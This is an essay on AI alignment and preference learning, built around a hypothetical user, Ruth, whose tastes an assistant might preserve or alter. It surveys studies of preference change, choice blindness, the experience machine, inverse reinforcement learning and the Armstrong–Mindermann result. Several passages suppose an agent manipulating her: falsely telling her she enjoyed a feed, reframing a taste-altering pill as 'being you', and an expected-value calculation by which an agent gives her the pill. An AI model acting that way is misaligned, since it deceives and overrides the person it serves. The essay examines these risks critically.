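On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. Similarly, the gamblers wavered only when the prize made the bet a close call. This inconsistency is not by itself evidence that anyone's moral views changed.

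To look for a change in the views themselves, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the predictions of the models from different sessions on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The predictions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

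They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 people who were below the median both in how steadily they answered and in how well their session models agreed, the models' errors grew with the number of questions since training, clearly for three of the four sessions used. Models trained on these people's own answers were also wrong more often than models for the steadiest group, by up to 16 percentage points. The growth over time is more telling, because if a person's views are fixed and her answers are merely noisy, a model should be wrong about as often next week as tomorrow.

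How an agent should handle changed answers depends on why they changed. If people answered differently because they were tired or distracted, the agent should average their answers, since the errors will tend to cancel out. If people were working out what they think, the agent should give more weight to their later answers, because averaging would mix their considered view with one they have abandoned.

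We often can't tell the two cases apart from people's choices alone. In the study, many people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Someone who began by weighing all eight might end up looking almost entirely at life years gained. She may have concluded that this is what matters, or she may have grown tired of reading the other seven. Both explanations predict the same answers, much as a bias and a second self did for Ruth's choice between a film and a concert. Keswani and colleagues therefore want future studies to ask people for their reasons.

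The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. In some rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. People noticed about a quarter of the swaps at most. The rest of the time they showed what psychologists call choice blindness, explaining a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

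People can also fail to notice when someone switches a food or drink they chose or reverses a moral opinion they gave. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the other one when they sampled their choice again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a survey on moral questions after people had completed it. Of 160 people, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own, and many argued for it.

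None of these choices mattered much to the people who made them, and people would notice a swap in a choice as important as a spouse. But the experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence that a person held a preference before she explained it. They also suggest that misleading people about what they chose can create a preference. When people in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014) chose between the same faces again, they tended to favour those they wrongly believed they had picked the first time. An agent that falsely told Ruth she used to enjoy the feed a lot might get her to explain why, and then to like it a little more.

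### Holding on to a chosen goal

People find something more attractive when they believe they chose it, and actually choosing it has a similar effect. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews evidence that people stick with goals simply because they selected them. In one experiment, adults and children picked one of two goals and learned what each would require either before or after picking. Those who learned this afterwards strongly tended to stay with their goal. They had not yet spent any time, money or effort on it, so regret over wasted investments can't be the whole explanation.

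The review argues that this stubbornness is often useful. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne doesn't have to consider every restaurant and recipe she comes across, and her housemate can safely buy the pasta. Her decision also protects her from temptation, because she is less likely to notice the takeaway on her way home. This could help counter the present bias that undoes Ruth's plans for a concert.

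Goals also motivate people when the underlying value is too abstract to guide the next step. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people take up a sport for company or exercise but want to win once the game starts. A player can work out where to run from wanting to score, but not from wanting to be healthy and have friends. However, people can keep a goal after it stops serving the value behind it. A player may keep trying to win when the game is no longer good for his health or his friendships.

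A goal that lasts for years may still serve the value behind it, or it may have lasted because the person stopped looking at alternatives. Holton and colleagues describe a study in which the people most committed to a goal were the worst at reporting information about the other options. If Ruth has gone to a weekly film club for six years, an agent can't tell from her attendance whether she still enjoys it. The agent could ask her how she felt on the way home, or suggest that she skip a week.

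### Lasting goals and useful instructions

Abstract goals seem to last longer than concrete ones. Ruth may drop the film club within a year and still want enjoyable evenings at seventy. This is partly a matter of logic. As long as she wants the film club as a way to enjoy her evenings, she also wants enjoyable evenings, but she can give up the club and keep the broader goal. The broader goal therefore lasts at least as long as any particular way of pursuing it.

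The same logic makes the broader goal less useful to an agent. A goal gives an agent more guidance when it rules out more plans. "Go to the film club on Thursday" rules out nearly everything else that evening. "Enjoy life" permits the film club, the opera, the feed for someone who likes it, and the pill. Describing Ruth's goals broadly enough can remove almost any change from them, just as describing her options finely enough could remove any cycle from her preferences.

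The survey evidence for this trade-off is weaker than the logic. The studies don't show that values outlast life goals, because they differ in age group, interval and questionnaire, and only some correct for measurement error. Atherton and colleagues place values above life goals, and life goals above everyday projects, in a hierarchy of motives, so one might expect values to have the highest correlations, but a proper test would follow the same people's values, goals and projects together. There is better evidence that people change their means before their ends. Holton and colleagues cite evidence that people are very flexible about how to carry out a goal but rigid about the goal itself. For example, a cook whose shop has run out of lasagne sheets will drive to another shop before she considers a different recipe.

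The enjoyment goal avoids some of this problem because it refers to Ruth's tastes without listing them. An agent that learns what she currently enjoys can turn "Give me evenings I enjoy" into a particular film or phone call. When her tastes change, the agent can choose something else under the same goal. This works only as long as she still cares about enjoyment, and the agent also needs a rule for choosing between her earlier and later tastes when they conflict.

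Religious conversion can break the first of these conditions. Suppose Ruth converts at 35 to a strict faith and comes to think that evenings are for prayer and service. "Live a good life" survives the conversion, but the agent can't use it to decide whether to book a film. "Enjoy my evenings" might survive too, if she finds a deeper joy in prayer. Or she might say that enjoyment was never the point, which would show that even a fairly abstract goal isn't always permanent. In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* (1999), Raymond Paloutzian, James Richardson and Lewis Rambo reviewed the research and concluded that conversion has little effect on basic personality traits but can profoundly change a person's goals, identity and sense of what life means.

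Few people go through a change like that in any given year, and religious goals kept their rank better than any others in the Berkeley study. But the correlation across a group can be high even if a few members change completely. An agent relying on the group's record would be badly wrong about what matters most to those few.

Becoming a parent is more common and usually doesn't change how the goal is worded. Before Ruth has a child, her goal of caring for her family might mean phoning her mother on Sundays and lending her brother money. Afterwards, it takes up most of her evenings. She could rate the goal the same on a questionnaire before and after the birth, but an agent still following the old details would keep offering her tickets to concerts that clash with the baby's bedtime.

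Parenthood may also change the values themselves. *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Sointu Leikas and Markku Verkasalo, 2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted toward conservation. The German activists' openness to change dipped during their thirties and returned to its earlier level by their mid-forties, although in the representative German sample it declined overall. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers and young families may have left the activists no capacity for it, but say that this is speculation. If they are right, an agent that concluded when an activist was 35 that she no longer cared for adventure would have been wrong within about ten years.

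## The goal of going on enjoying life with one's tastes unaltered

Ruth might say, in summary, that she wants to be happy. An agent that took her at her word could base its objective on any of three theories of what makes a life go well, but none of them would lead it to the enjoyment goal.

The handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) describes hedonism as roughly the view that all and only positive experiences are good for a person. A hedonistic agent would give Ruth the pill, because it would raise her enjoyment of an evening on the feed from 2 to 9. If her enjoyment of a concert would be 7 under her present tastes, an agent whose goal is for her to go on enjoying life with those tastes unaltered would book the concert instead.

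*Desire satisfaction* is the view that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. Ruth wants to keep her tastes, so an agent that serves the desires she has today will also withhold the pill. But an agent that counts how many of her desires come true at each moment can do well by giving her desires that are easier to satisfy, such as a craving for the feed. The enjoyment goal also doesn't cover desires for things that don't affect Ruth's enjoyment, such as wanting her brother's marriage to last even if she never hears how it went.

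*Life satisfaction* is a person's own judgment of her life as a whole. She can be satisfied with a life of hard duty, or dissatisfied with a pleasant one that she thinks she wasted. An agent could make her more satisfied by lowering her standards, much as a marathon runner would be more satisfied with her time if her target were easier. If it did this to Ruth, she would be more satisfied only because she expected less of her life. Her evenings would be no better, and she would still dislike the feed.

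Ruth can have the enjoyment goal whichever theory of what is good for her is right, because her goals depend on what she is disposed to bring about. The evidence on whether real people have this goal comes mostly from surveys about imaginary machines and pills.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The user floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain and experiences writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to pick the next two years, and believes while she is inside that everything is really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody outside needs her. Nozick expected readers to refuse, and he concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. They also want to do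 things rather than only experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

The machine is an odd test of the enjoyment goal because it doesn't change people's tastes. If Ruth loves concerts and dislikes the feed, it gives her concerts. The tank satisfies both clauses of the goal, taken literally, better than any real evening would, so an agent with the literal goal would have a reason to put her there. People's refusal of the machine is therefore evidence that the two clauses together leave something out, not that people object to having their tastes altered.

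What they leave out may be a separate goal, such as staying in touch with reality, or it may already be part of what people mean by enjoying something. In a version from 1989, Nozick describes a man who takes pride in his art and his family without knowing that the critics only pretend to admire him, his partner has secret affairs and his children detest him. Nozick argues that the man takes pleasure in the things he believes to be true, and not merely in believing them. If Ruth's tastes work this way, she enjoys evenings with her friend, and she would mistake a perfect imitation of her friend for what she enjoys. Whoever writes her reward function would have to decide whether it scores her actual situation or the situation as it seems to her, since the tank gets a high score only in the second case.

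Most people in the surveys refuse the experience machine, though the majority varies a lot in size. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario (84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) gave people a shorter version, and 71 percent refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. For *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers recruited 140 American adults online, and only 58 percent thought they should refuse. His scenario stressed that they had already tried the machine and found life in it vastly more enjoyable, which may explain part of the difference.

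Many people who refuse the machine don't accept the scenario as described. About a third of the students who turned down Weijers's machine cited reasons the scenario had excluded, such as the risk of a malfunction, and some mentioned their responsibilities to others. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such misreadings. In a study by Löhr that the encyclopedia describes, 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the scenario in some way, compared with 39 percent of laypeople.

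### Do people want enjoyment to continue?

The same line of research gives better evidence for the continuation clause. Weijers asked 77 students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened there. Boris must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and 55 percent of the students thought the machine would be best for him.

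In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people online about a modified version. Boris's best experiences were now split evenly between the machine and reality, and he would be equally happy in either. This time 73 of the 81 chose reality for him. Rowland concludes that many people value both pleasure and contact with reality, and will give up reality if the difference in pleasure is large enough. Extra enjoyment evidently matters a great deal, though the size of the shift is only a rough guide because the two samples differ.

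The encyclopedia objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this by asking everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. That is a fair reply, although the choice blindness experiments are a reason not to rely too heavily on people's explanations.

"Going on" enjoying life is also vaguer than it sounds. Nozick compares a life that gets steadily happier with one that gets steadily less happy but has the same total happiness. He thinks most people would prefer the first and would even give up some happiness to have it. An agent that only added up Ruth's enjoyment might schedule all the best concerts this year and leave her with nothing to look forward to. Nozick also doubts that people want to be happy at every moment, because they want other feelings too, such as being moved by a tragedy.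 Ruth might well say she enjoyed a sad film, but an agent that measured her enjoyment by her smiles would stop showing her sad films.

### Is the refusal a bias?

Suppose someone tells Ruth that her whole life so far has taken place in an experience machine and offers to unplug her. If she refused the tank because she values reality, she should now accept. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard put offers like this to students in 2010, with 24 students for each version. Only three wanted to unplug when their real life was in a maximum-security prison. Half wanted to stay in the machine even when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, he told students only that life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and 59 percent chose to stay.

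De Brigard explained these answers by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he uses it again, with risk aversion, to challenge Nozick's conclusion. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), also by Weijers, cites evidence for the bias from ordinary choices. In one study, researchers rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, then let them swap for free, and only about 10 percent did. In another, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of those with expensive, reliable power preferred to keep it, as did about 60 percent of those with cheap, unreliable power. Only 6 percent in each group wanted the other group's combination.

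Nobody thinks the students had a lasting goal of owning a mug. If Ruth's refusal of the pill is like their refusal to swap, then she is overvaluing tastes she happens to have and would have defended any others just as firmly. An assistant trying to help her would then discount the refusal, much as it might discount her memory of the one funny clip. Her refusal could also be a way of avoiding a brief unpleasant feeling. The encyclopedia suggests that people may turn down the machine partly because the idea of plugging in is distressing, as some people put off a dentist visit that would benefit them.

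The other interpretation is that people who cling to their present lives are pursuing a goal. Someone who wants to keep what she already cares about will refuse to enter the machine, and if she finds that she has always been in it, she will refuse to leave. Weijers allows that it can be rational to keep an object with no resale value, such as a child's first pair of shoes, because it brings back pleasant memories every time the parent sees it. So we have to ask whether a person's tastes are more like the shoes or the mug.

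Relationships explain a good part of the attachment. Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's scenarios because anyone who unplugs loses everyone she knows. Weijers tested how much this matters by telling a further 101 Americans that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own. The share who thought they should plug in rose from 42 to 68 percent, even though inside the machine they would meet only enhanced copies of these people. So for many of them, reality had mattered largely because of who was in it. Wanting to keep particular people is hardly a bias, but the non-alteration clause doesn't quite capture it, because the clause preserves a person's tastes and doesn't cover whether her friends stay.

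People are also more willing to accept the machine for someone else than for themselves. Weijers's 2018 talk reports that acceptance was 12 percentage points higher when students advised a stranger than when they chose for themselves, and *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) notes that some people who reject the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Weijers thinks judgments about a stranger are less biased, because people are more rational about lives they are detached from. But if people want to keep their own way of life, asking about a stranger removes that goal as well as the bias. Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, has no single way of life to keep. We therefore can't tell from the stranger surveys whether acceptance rose because the bias was removed or because the goal was.

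*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt in company, than less fundamental ones, such as their ability to concentrate. The most common reason for refusing, according to Medical Xpress' *Healthy people and enhancement drugs* (2008), was that the drug would "fundamentally change who I am". Simple status quo bias can't explain why people were more reluctant to change some traits than others, because a general reluctance to change should apply equally to all of them.

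Another explanation is that people think their characters are already good enough. *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a blog post about the studies, notes that few people wanted more empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted a better memory for facts, better maths or greater wakefulness. Weijers points out that nearly everyone considers themselves more moral than average, so they may see no need for a drug that makes them kinder. But most young people are unlikely to be as content with their self-control or confidence. The Psychologist reports that 78 percent of people in a 2016 study wanted more of at least one major personality trait, such as extraversion or emotional stability. So people do want to change, even in fairly deep ways, and the drug may put them off as much as the change does.

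An agent that can't tell whether Ruth's refusal is a bias or a goal can still compare the two possible mistakes. If the refusal is a bias and the agent respects it, Ruth misses some pleasant evenings, and the agent can ask her again next month. If the refusal is a goal and the agent gives her the pill anyway, she will thank the agent, and neither of them will have any reason to look for the mistake. This favours respecting the refusal, at least when waiting does her little harm.

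### Pills for pleasure, work and conscience

A pill would test the non-alteration clause more directly than the experience machine. Hindriks and Douven offered people a pill that gives them pleasurable experiences without cutting them off from the world, and 53 percent chose it, compared with 29 percent for the machine. So about half of those surveyed had no decisive objection to feeling pleasure that their surroundings would not normally give them. The encyclopedia argues that the pill raises a different question, because people must choose between pleasure and having feelings that suit the situation, rather than between pleasure and reality.

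Whether these people agreed to have their tastes altered depends on how the pill works. If it only lifts their mood for an evening, it counts as part of the situation, and the non-alteration clause permits it. The clause forbids a pill that permanently changes what they enjoy. The survey is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that people object to artificial pleasure than against the claim that they object to permanent changes in their tastes.

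If Ruth checked insurance forms for about forty hours a week, a pill that permanently made the work delightful would add enormously to her enjoyment. She might still object that forms are not worth delighting in. Nozick says people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and a life of blissful form-checking may not be one. But this objection could be snobbery about other people's jobs, and plenty of people enjoy careful routine work without any pill.

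The pill would also affect the rest of Ruth's life. Her boredom makes her look for a more interesting job, complain when her employer adds another hundred forms, and leave at five to see her friends. Someone who loves the forms might do none of this. Ruth's tastes help guide her choices, so changing one taste can also change her choices about other things. She could get much of the benefit by listening to music while she works. That would make the hours more enjoyable by changing her situation, and she would still notice if the job got worse.

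A pill that removes a moral aversion is a different case. Suppose Ruth stopped eating meat because of how farms treat animals, and the sight of a steak now upsets her. A pill that let her enjoy steak with a clear conscience would let her eat happily in many more restaurants. She would still refuse it, probably because she thinks eating the steak is wrong and the pill would make her do it without changing anything for the animals. The enjoyment goal also rules out the pill, but only because it would alter her tastes, which isn't her reason for refusing. Even if Ruth didn't care about keeping her tastes, an agent should not secretly remove the feelings that keep her from doing what she thinks is wrong.

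Riis and colleagues found that how morally acceptable people thought it was to enhance a trait strongly predicted whether they wanted the enhancement to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. People seem to decide whether to take an enhancement mainly by considering who they would become. An agent that asked Ruth only whether a change was morally acceptable would learn little about whether she wanted it.

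Some aversions that feel moral should be given up. A man who grew up among bigots may feel disgust when he sees two men holding hands, know that the feeling is unjustified, and wish he could be rid of it. If an AI agent must keep his tastes unaltered, it must preserve this disgust as well as his love for his children.

### Three readings of "unaltered"

Someone who wants her tastes "unaltered" could mean that they must never change, that the agent must not change them, or that they may change only in ways she endorses. Ruth's refusal of the pill fits all three interpretations, because the pill would change her tastes, the agent would supply it, and she doesn't endorse the change. In other cases, the three interpretations have different implications.

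If tastes must never change, Ruth can't come to like opera. Depression raises a more serious objection. People with depression often lose the ability to enjoy things they used to love, so an agent that freezes a depressed person's tastes preserves her illness. Withholding treatment because she currently enjoys nothing would be cruel. In an exploratory analysis, Weijers found that people who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more likely to think they should enter the experience machine. He tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the result could be chance, but it fits the idea that a person has less reason to keep a life she isn't enjoying.

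We could defend the goal of keeping tastes unaltered by choosing an earlier date, so that treating a depressed patient counts as restoring the tastes she had before she fell ill. This works if her depression began last spring, but if she has been depressed since she was twelve, it would mean giving her a twelve-year-old's tastes. It also doesn't help with the reformed bigot, whose earlier tastes were no better.

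The second reading forbids only the agent from changing a person's tastes, so Ruth can still discover opera through a friend and a depressed person can still recover with her doctor. It fails when people ask the agent for help changing their own tastes. Someone who drinks too much may ask it to find a medicine that makes alcohol less pleasurable and to remind her to take it. Helping her would change what she enjoys, so under this reading the agent must refuse. Addiction also involves craving things one no longer likes, and an agent that left her alone would leave those cravings intact too.

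This reading is also too weak, since it forbids only the agent's own influence. If Ruth's employer puts the form-checking pill in the office coffee, or a video company gradually trains her to love its feed, the agent still meets its objective because it didn't influence her. Ruth would expect a friend who knew about the coffee to tell her. We could add a duty to protect her from other people's influence, but then the agent would need a way to distinguish an employer's pill from a friend's enthusiasm for opera. The obvious way is to ask which of them Ruth would endorse.

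The third reading allows her tastes to change only in ways she endorses. It gives sensible answers in most of these cases. It permits treatment for depression and drinking, opera lessons and the loss of a prejudice, and it rules out the employer's coffee. It also fits Nozick's follow-up to his thought experiment, a *transformation machine* that turns people into the sort of person they would like to be while they remain themselves. He says surely nobody would use it to become as they wished and then plug into the experience machine. He doesn't claim they would refuse the transformation itself, although he finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

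But endorsement can depend on wording. Riis and colleagues tested advertising slogans and found that when one presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested in improving fundamental traits, and their usual preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. In a passage that the Institute for the Future quotes, they cite a real antidepressant slogan, "Paxil gets you back to being you". This may be exactly right for someone recovering from depression. But an agent could use the same words to sell Ruth her pill, by telling her it would bring out the relaxed person she has always been underneath. If she then agrees, her endorsement isn't stable across descriptions, and the agent has no more reason to rely on it than an advertiser would.

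### Endorsing a taste one does not yet have

Acquired tastes raise a different problem for endorsement, because a person may choose to pursue one before she can see what is good about it. Suppose Ruth finds opera long and shrill but signs up for a course on it, because people she respects love opera and she would like to hear what they hear. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that people can rationally work toward values they don't yet have. An aspiring opera lover acts on reasons she knows are incomplete, and she expects to understand them properly only after taking the course. If the agent asks her today why opera is worth loving, she will give a poor answer.

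An agent that demanded full and informed endorsement before any change would block opera lessons. An agent that accepted any vague wish would permit too much, since Ruth might also vaguely wish to be the sort of person who finds the feed relaxing. She welcomes the course and refuses the pill, even though both would leave her enjoying something she now dislikes. The two differ in how the change comes about. In the course she hears more in the music each week, can compare it with what her teacher told her, and can quit if it still sounds shrill in March. The pill teaches her nothing about the feed, and after one dose she would no longer want to back out.

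L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes choices where even this may not be enough. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. In the vampire case, friends who have already changed all say it is wonderful, but they are judging as vampires, and no human can know what it is like. Someone deciding whether she would enjoy it can use either her present tastes, which don't cover the case, or the tastes she would have afterwards, which would make her glad she did it. The pill has the same structure, so an agent that waited for Ruth to endorse the change afterwards would always get her endorsement.

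Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who they would become. An agent can ask beforehand whether someone wants to find out. Ruth can answer that about being a mother, even though she can't say whether she would enjoy it as a mother does. Her answer about the pill would presumably still be no, since she isn't curious about who she would be if she loved the feed.

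The most defensible reading of "unaltered" is therefore that Ruth's tastes may change only through a process she endorses before it begins. She should know what the process involves even if she can't know how it will feel, she should give the same answer when someone describes it less attractively, and she should be able to stop partway where that is possible. A drawback of these conditions is that a severely depressed person may refuse every treatment because she can't believe any would work, and the agent would have to respect a refusal she would later regret. Other people, such as a doctor, may be entitled to press her harder than the agent is.

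None of the surveys asked the same people about both clauses on this reading, so we don't know how many people have the goal in this form. A better survey would ask each person to choose between evenings she would enjoy with her present tastes and better evenings with tastes changed by a drug, and would vary how much better they were. It would ask about a taste she considers part of herself and one she doesn't, and describe the drug both as a treatment and as an alteration. Someone whose goal includes keeping her tastes unaltered would refuse the drug under both descriptions unless the improvement was large, and perhaps even then. Others might accept the drug for slightly better evenings, and an agent that refused to change their tastes would be protecting something they don't value.

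## Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

A survey can cover only goals its designers thought of, and people's answers change with the wording. An agent with access to Ruth's phone and calendar could instead watch what she does for a year and infer what she wants. Machine learning researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The system looks for the reward function behind a person's behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it.

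### From behaviour to a reward function

The agent needs a record of what Ruth did in each situation, a list of candidate reward functions, and an assumed planner that predicts what a person with a given reward function would do. It runs the planner on each candidate and calculates how probable Ruth's choices would be under it. The agent then becomes more confident in the candidates that make her choices probable and less confident in the rest.

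The simplest planner always picks the best available action, but then a single slip by Ruth would rule out her true reward function. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. The chance of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

P(action) ∝ e^(α × value)

The value of an action is the total reward Ruth can expect from taking it, including any rewards that come later. The number e is about 2.72, and α controls how random her choices are. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) explain in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a person with an α of 0 chooses at random, and a person with a very high α nearly always chooses the best action.

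Suppose the agent considers two candidates. In one, a film is worth 2 to Ruth and the feed is worth 1. In the other, the values are swapped. With α at 1, the rule gives these chances that she opens the feed on any evening:

If she prefers films: e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27

If she prefers the feed: e² / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.73

Each evening Ruth spends on the feed multiplies the odds that she prefers it to films by about 2.7, and each evening she spends on a film divides them by the same amount. If the agent starts with even odds, and Ruth spends five evenings on the feed and two on films, the odds rise to about 20 to 1.

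This reasoning works if Ruth's slips are random, because someone who prefers films would then watch more films in the long run. But her phone buzzes every evening and always draws her to the feed. After four weeks like this one, the agent would put the odds that she prefers the feed at about 160,000 to 1, even though she still dislikes it. More data only makes the agent more confident in its mistake. Assuming more noise would lower the odds but never reverse them, because under this rule the option a person picks most often always looks like the one she values most. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoker's behaviour well without identifying what the smoker values.

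The agent can also go wrong by leaving Ruth's actual goal off its list of candidates. Both candidates above score only how she spends an evening, so neither can express her wish to keep her tastes as they are. Nobody has ever offered her the pill, so a year of evenings can't show whether she would take it. To learn the non-alteration clause from behaviour, an agent would need candidates that also score changes in taste. It would then have to observe a choice that tests them, such as Ruth deleting an app because she notices she is starting to like it.

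### Any reward function fits any behaviour

If the assumed planner might be wrong, the agent could try to infer the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They write a person's behaviour as a planner applied to a reward function:

π = p(R)

The policy π is what Ruth would do in every possible situation. Her planner p, biases included, turns her reward function R into π. Even if the agent already knows π perfectly, so that watching her for longer would teach it nothing, it can't identify R from π alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The agent is like someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12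 and has to say what the first one is.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that fit whatever a person does. A *greedy* planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A *perverse* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. An *indifferent* planner ignores rewards, and its reward function gives 0 to everything.

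Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake whenever there is one in the kitchen. If her planner is greedy, she eats it because she values cake. If it is perverse, she hates cake and reliably does what she hates. If it is indifferent, she eats cake out of habit and has no goal.

Now Ruth asks her housemate not to keep any cake in the house. The request is also part of her behaviour, so it belongs to π, and the degenerate pairs still fit, although a friend would conclude that she enjoys cake, wants to eat less of it and knows she can't resist it. The greedy Ruth gets a reward of 1 for eating cake when it is there and another for making the request when the shopping comes up. She considers only the immediate reward, so it doesn't matter to her that the request means there will be no more cake. The perverse Ruth hates making the request as much as she hates cake, and the indifferent Ruth eats cake and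 makes the request out of habit.

We could reject the greedy pair because a list of what Ruth does is not a goal. That is a good reason, but it comes from our idea of what a goal is, and we could not have got it from observing Ruth.

The three pairs make identical predictions about Ruth but would lead an agent to help her in very different ways. An agent that accepted the greedy pair would conclude that she already gets everything she wants. One that accepted the perverse pair would try to stop her from doing anything she currently does, including asking for a house without cake. One that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to withhold the pill, because nothing matters to Ruth.

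Choosing wrongly could do a lot of harm. An agent's *regret* is how much worse Ruth does under its policy than under the best one, measured by her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an agent does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret for some reward function. Suppose a house with cake is worth 1 to Ruth and a house without it −1, or the other way round, and the agent can't tell which. If it chooses wrongly, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1 in either case. It can't guarantee less, because favouring one option increases its regret if she wants the other.

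### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. A degenerate pair needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

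The explanation a friend would give is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Ruth's biases is and when it operates. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann ask why irrelevant numbers seem to shift the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Even if the friend's explanation were short, there would be another of about the same length, in which the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner pursues the lowest score. An agent therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Ruth loves concerts or hates them.

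Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the degenerate and reversed pairs, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and support this with examples. Someone could design a language in which the friend's explanation has the shortest program, but only by knowing the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, which doesn't remove the problem, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement rules out the three pairs but allows mixtures of them, such as a Ruth who is greedy in some situations and indifferent in others.

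People still judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people didn't learn these *normative assumptions* from observation. An agent needs such assumptions too, however capable it is, because the proof applies even to an agent that predicts human behaviour perfectly.

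The case of the pill depends on such an assumption. Suppose an agent gives the pill to Ruth, and she then spends every evening happily on the feed. She may be rational throughout and now have a reward function that favours the feed. Or her reward function may never have changed, and the agent has overridden her planner, so her evenings are going badly by her own standard. Both explanations fit everything she does before and after the pill. Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind of contrast in an appendix to define when an agent overrides someone's preferences.

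They also show that an agent can gain by overriding a person even when it thinks the altered preferences probably don't count. Suppose an ordinary evening is worth 4 to Ruth, and an evening on the feed is worth 2 by her present tastes and 9 by the tastes the pill would give her. If the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the new tastes are the right measure, it values an evening on the feed after the pill at 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1. This is more than 4, so it gives her the pill.

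### Assuming a particular bias

One response is to tell the agent which mistakes people make. Evans and colleagues built present bias into the planner. Their simulated people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. They walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point. Beth foresees that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

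The program infers from Alice's route that she is either very erratic or naive about temptation. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. An agent that assumed she was rational apart from random errors would miss this possibility.

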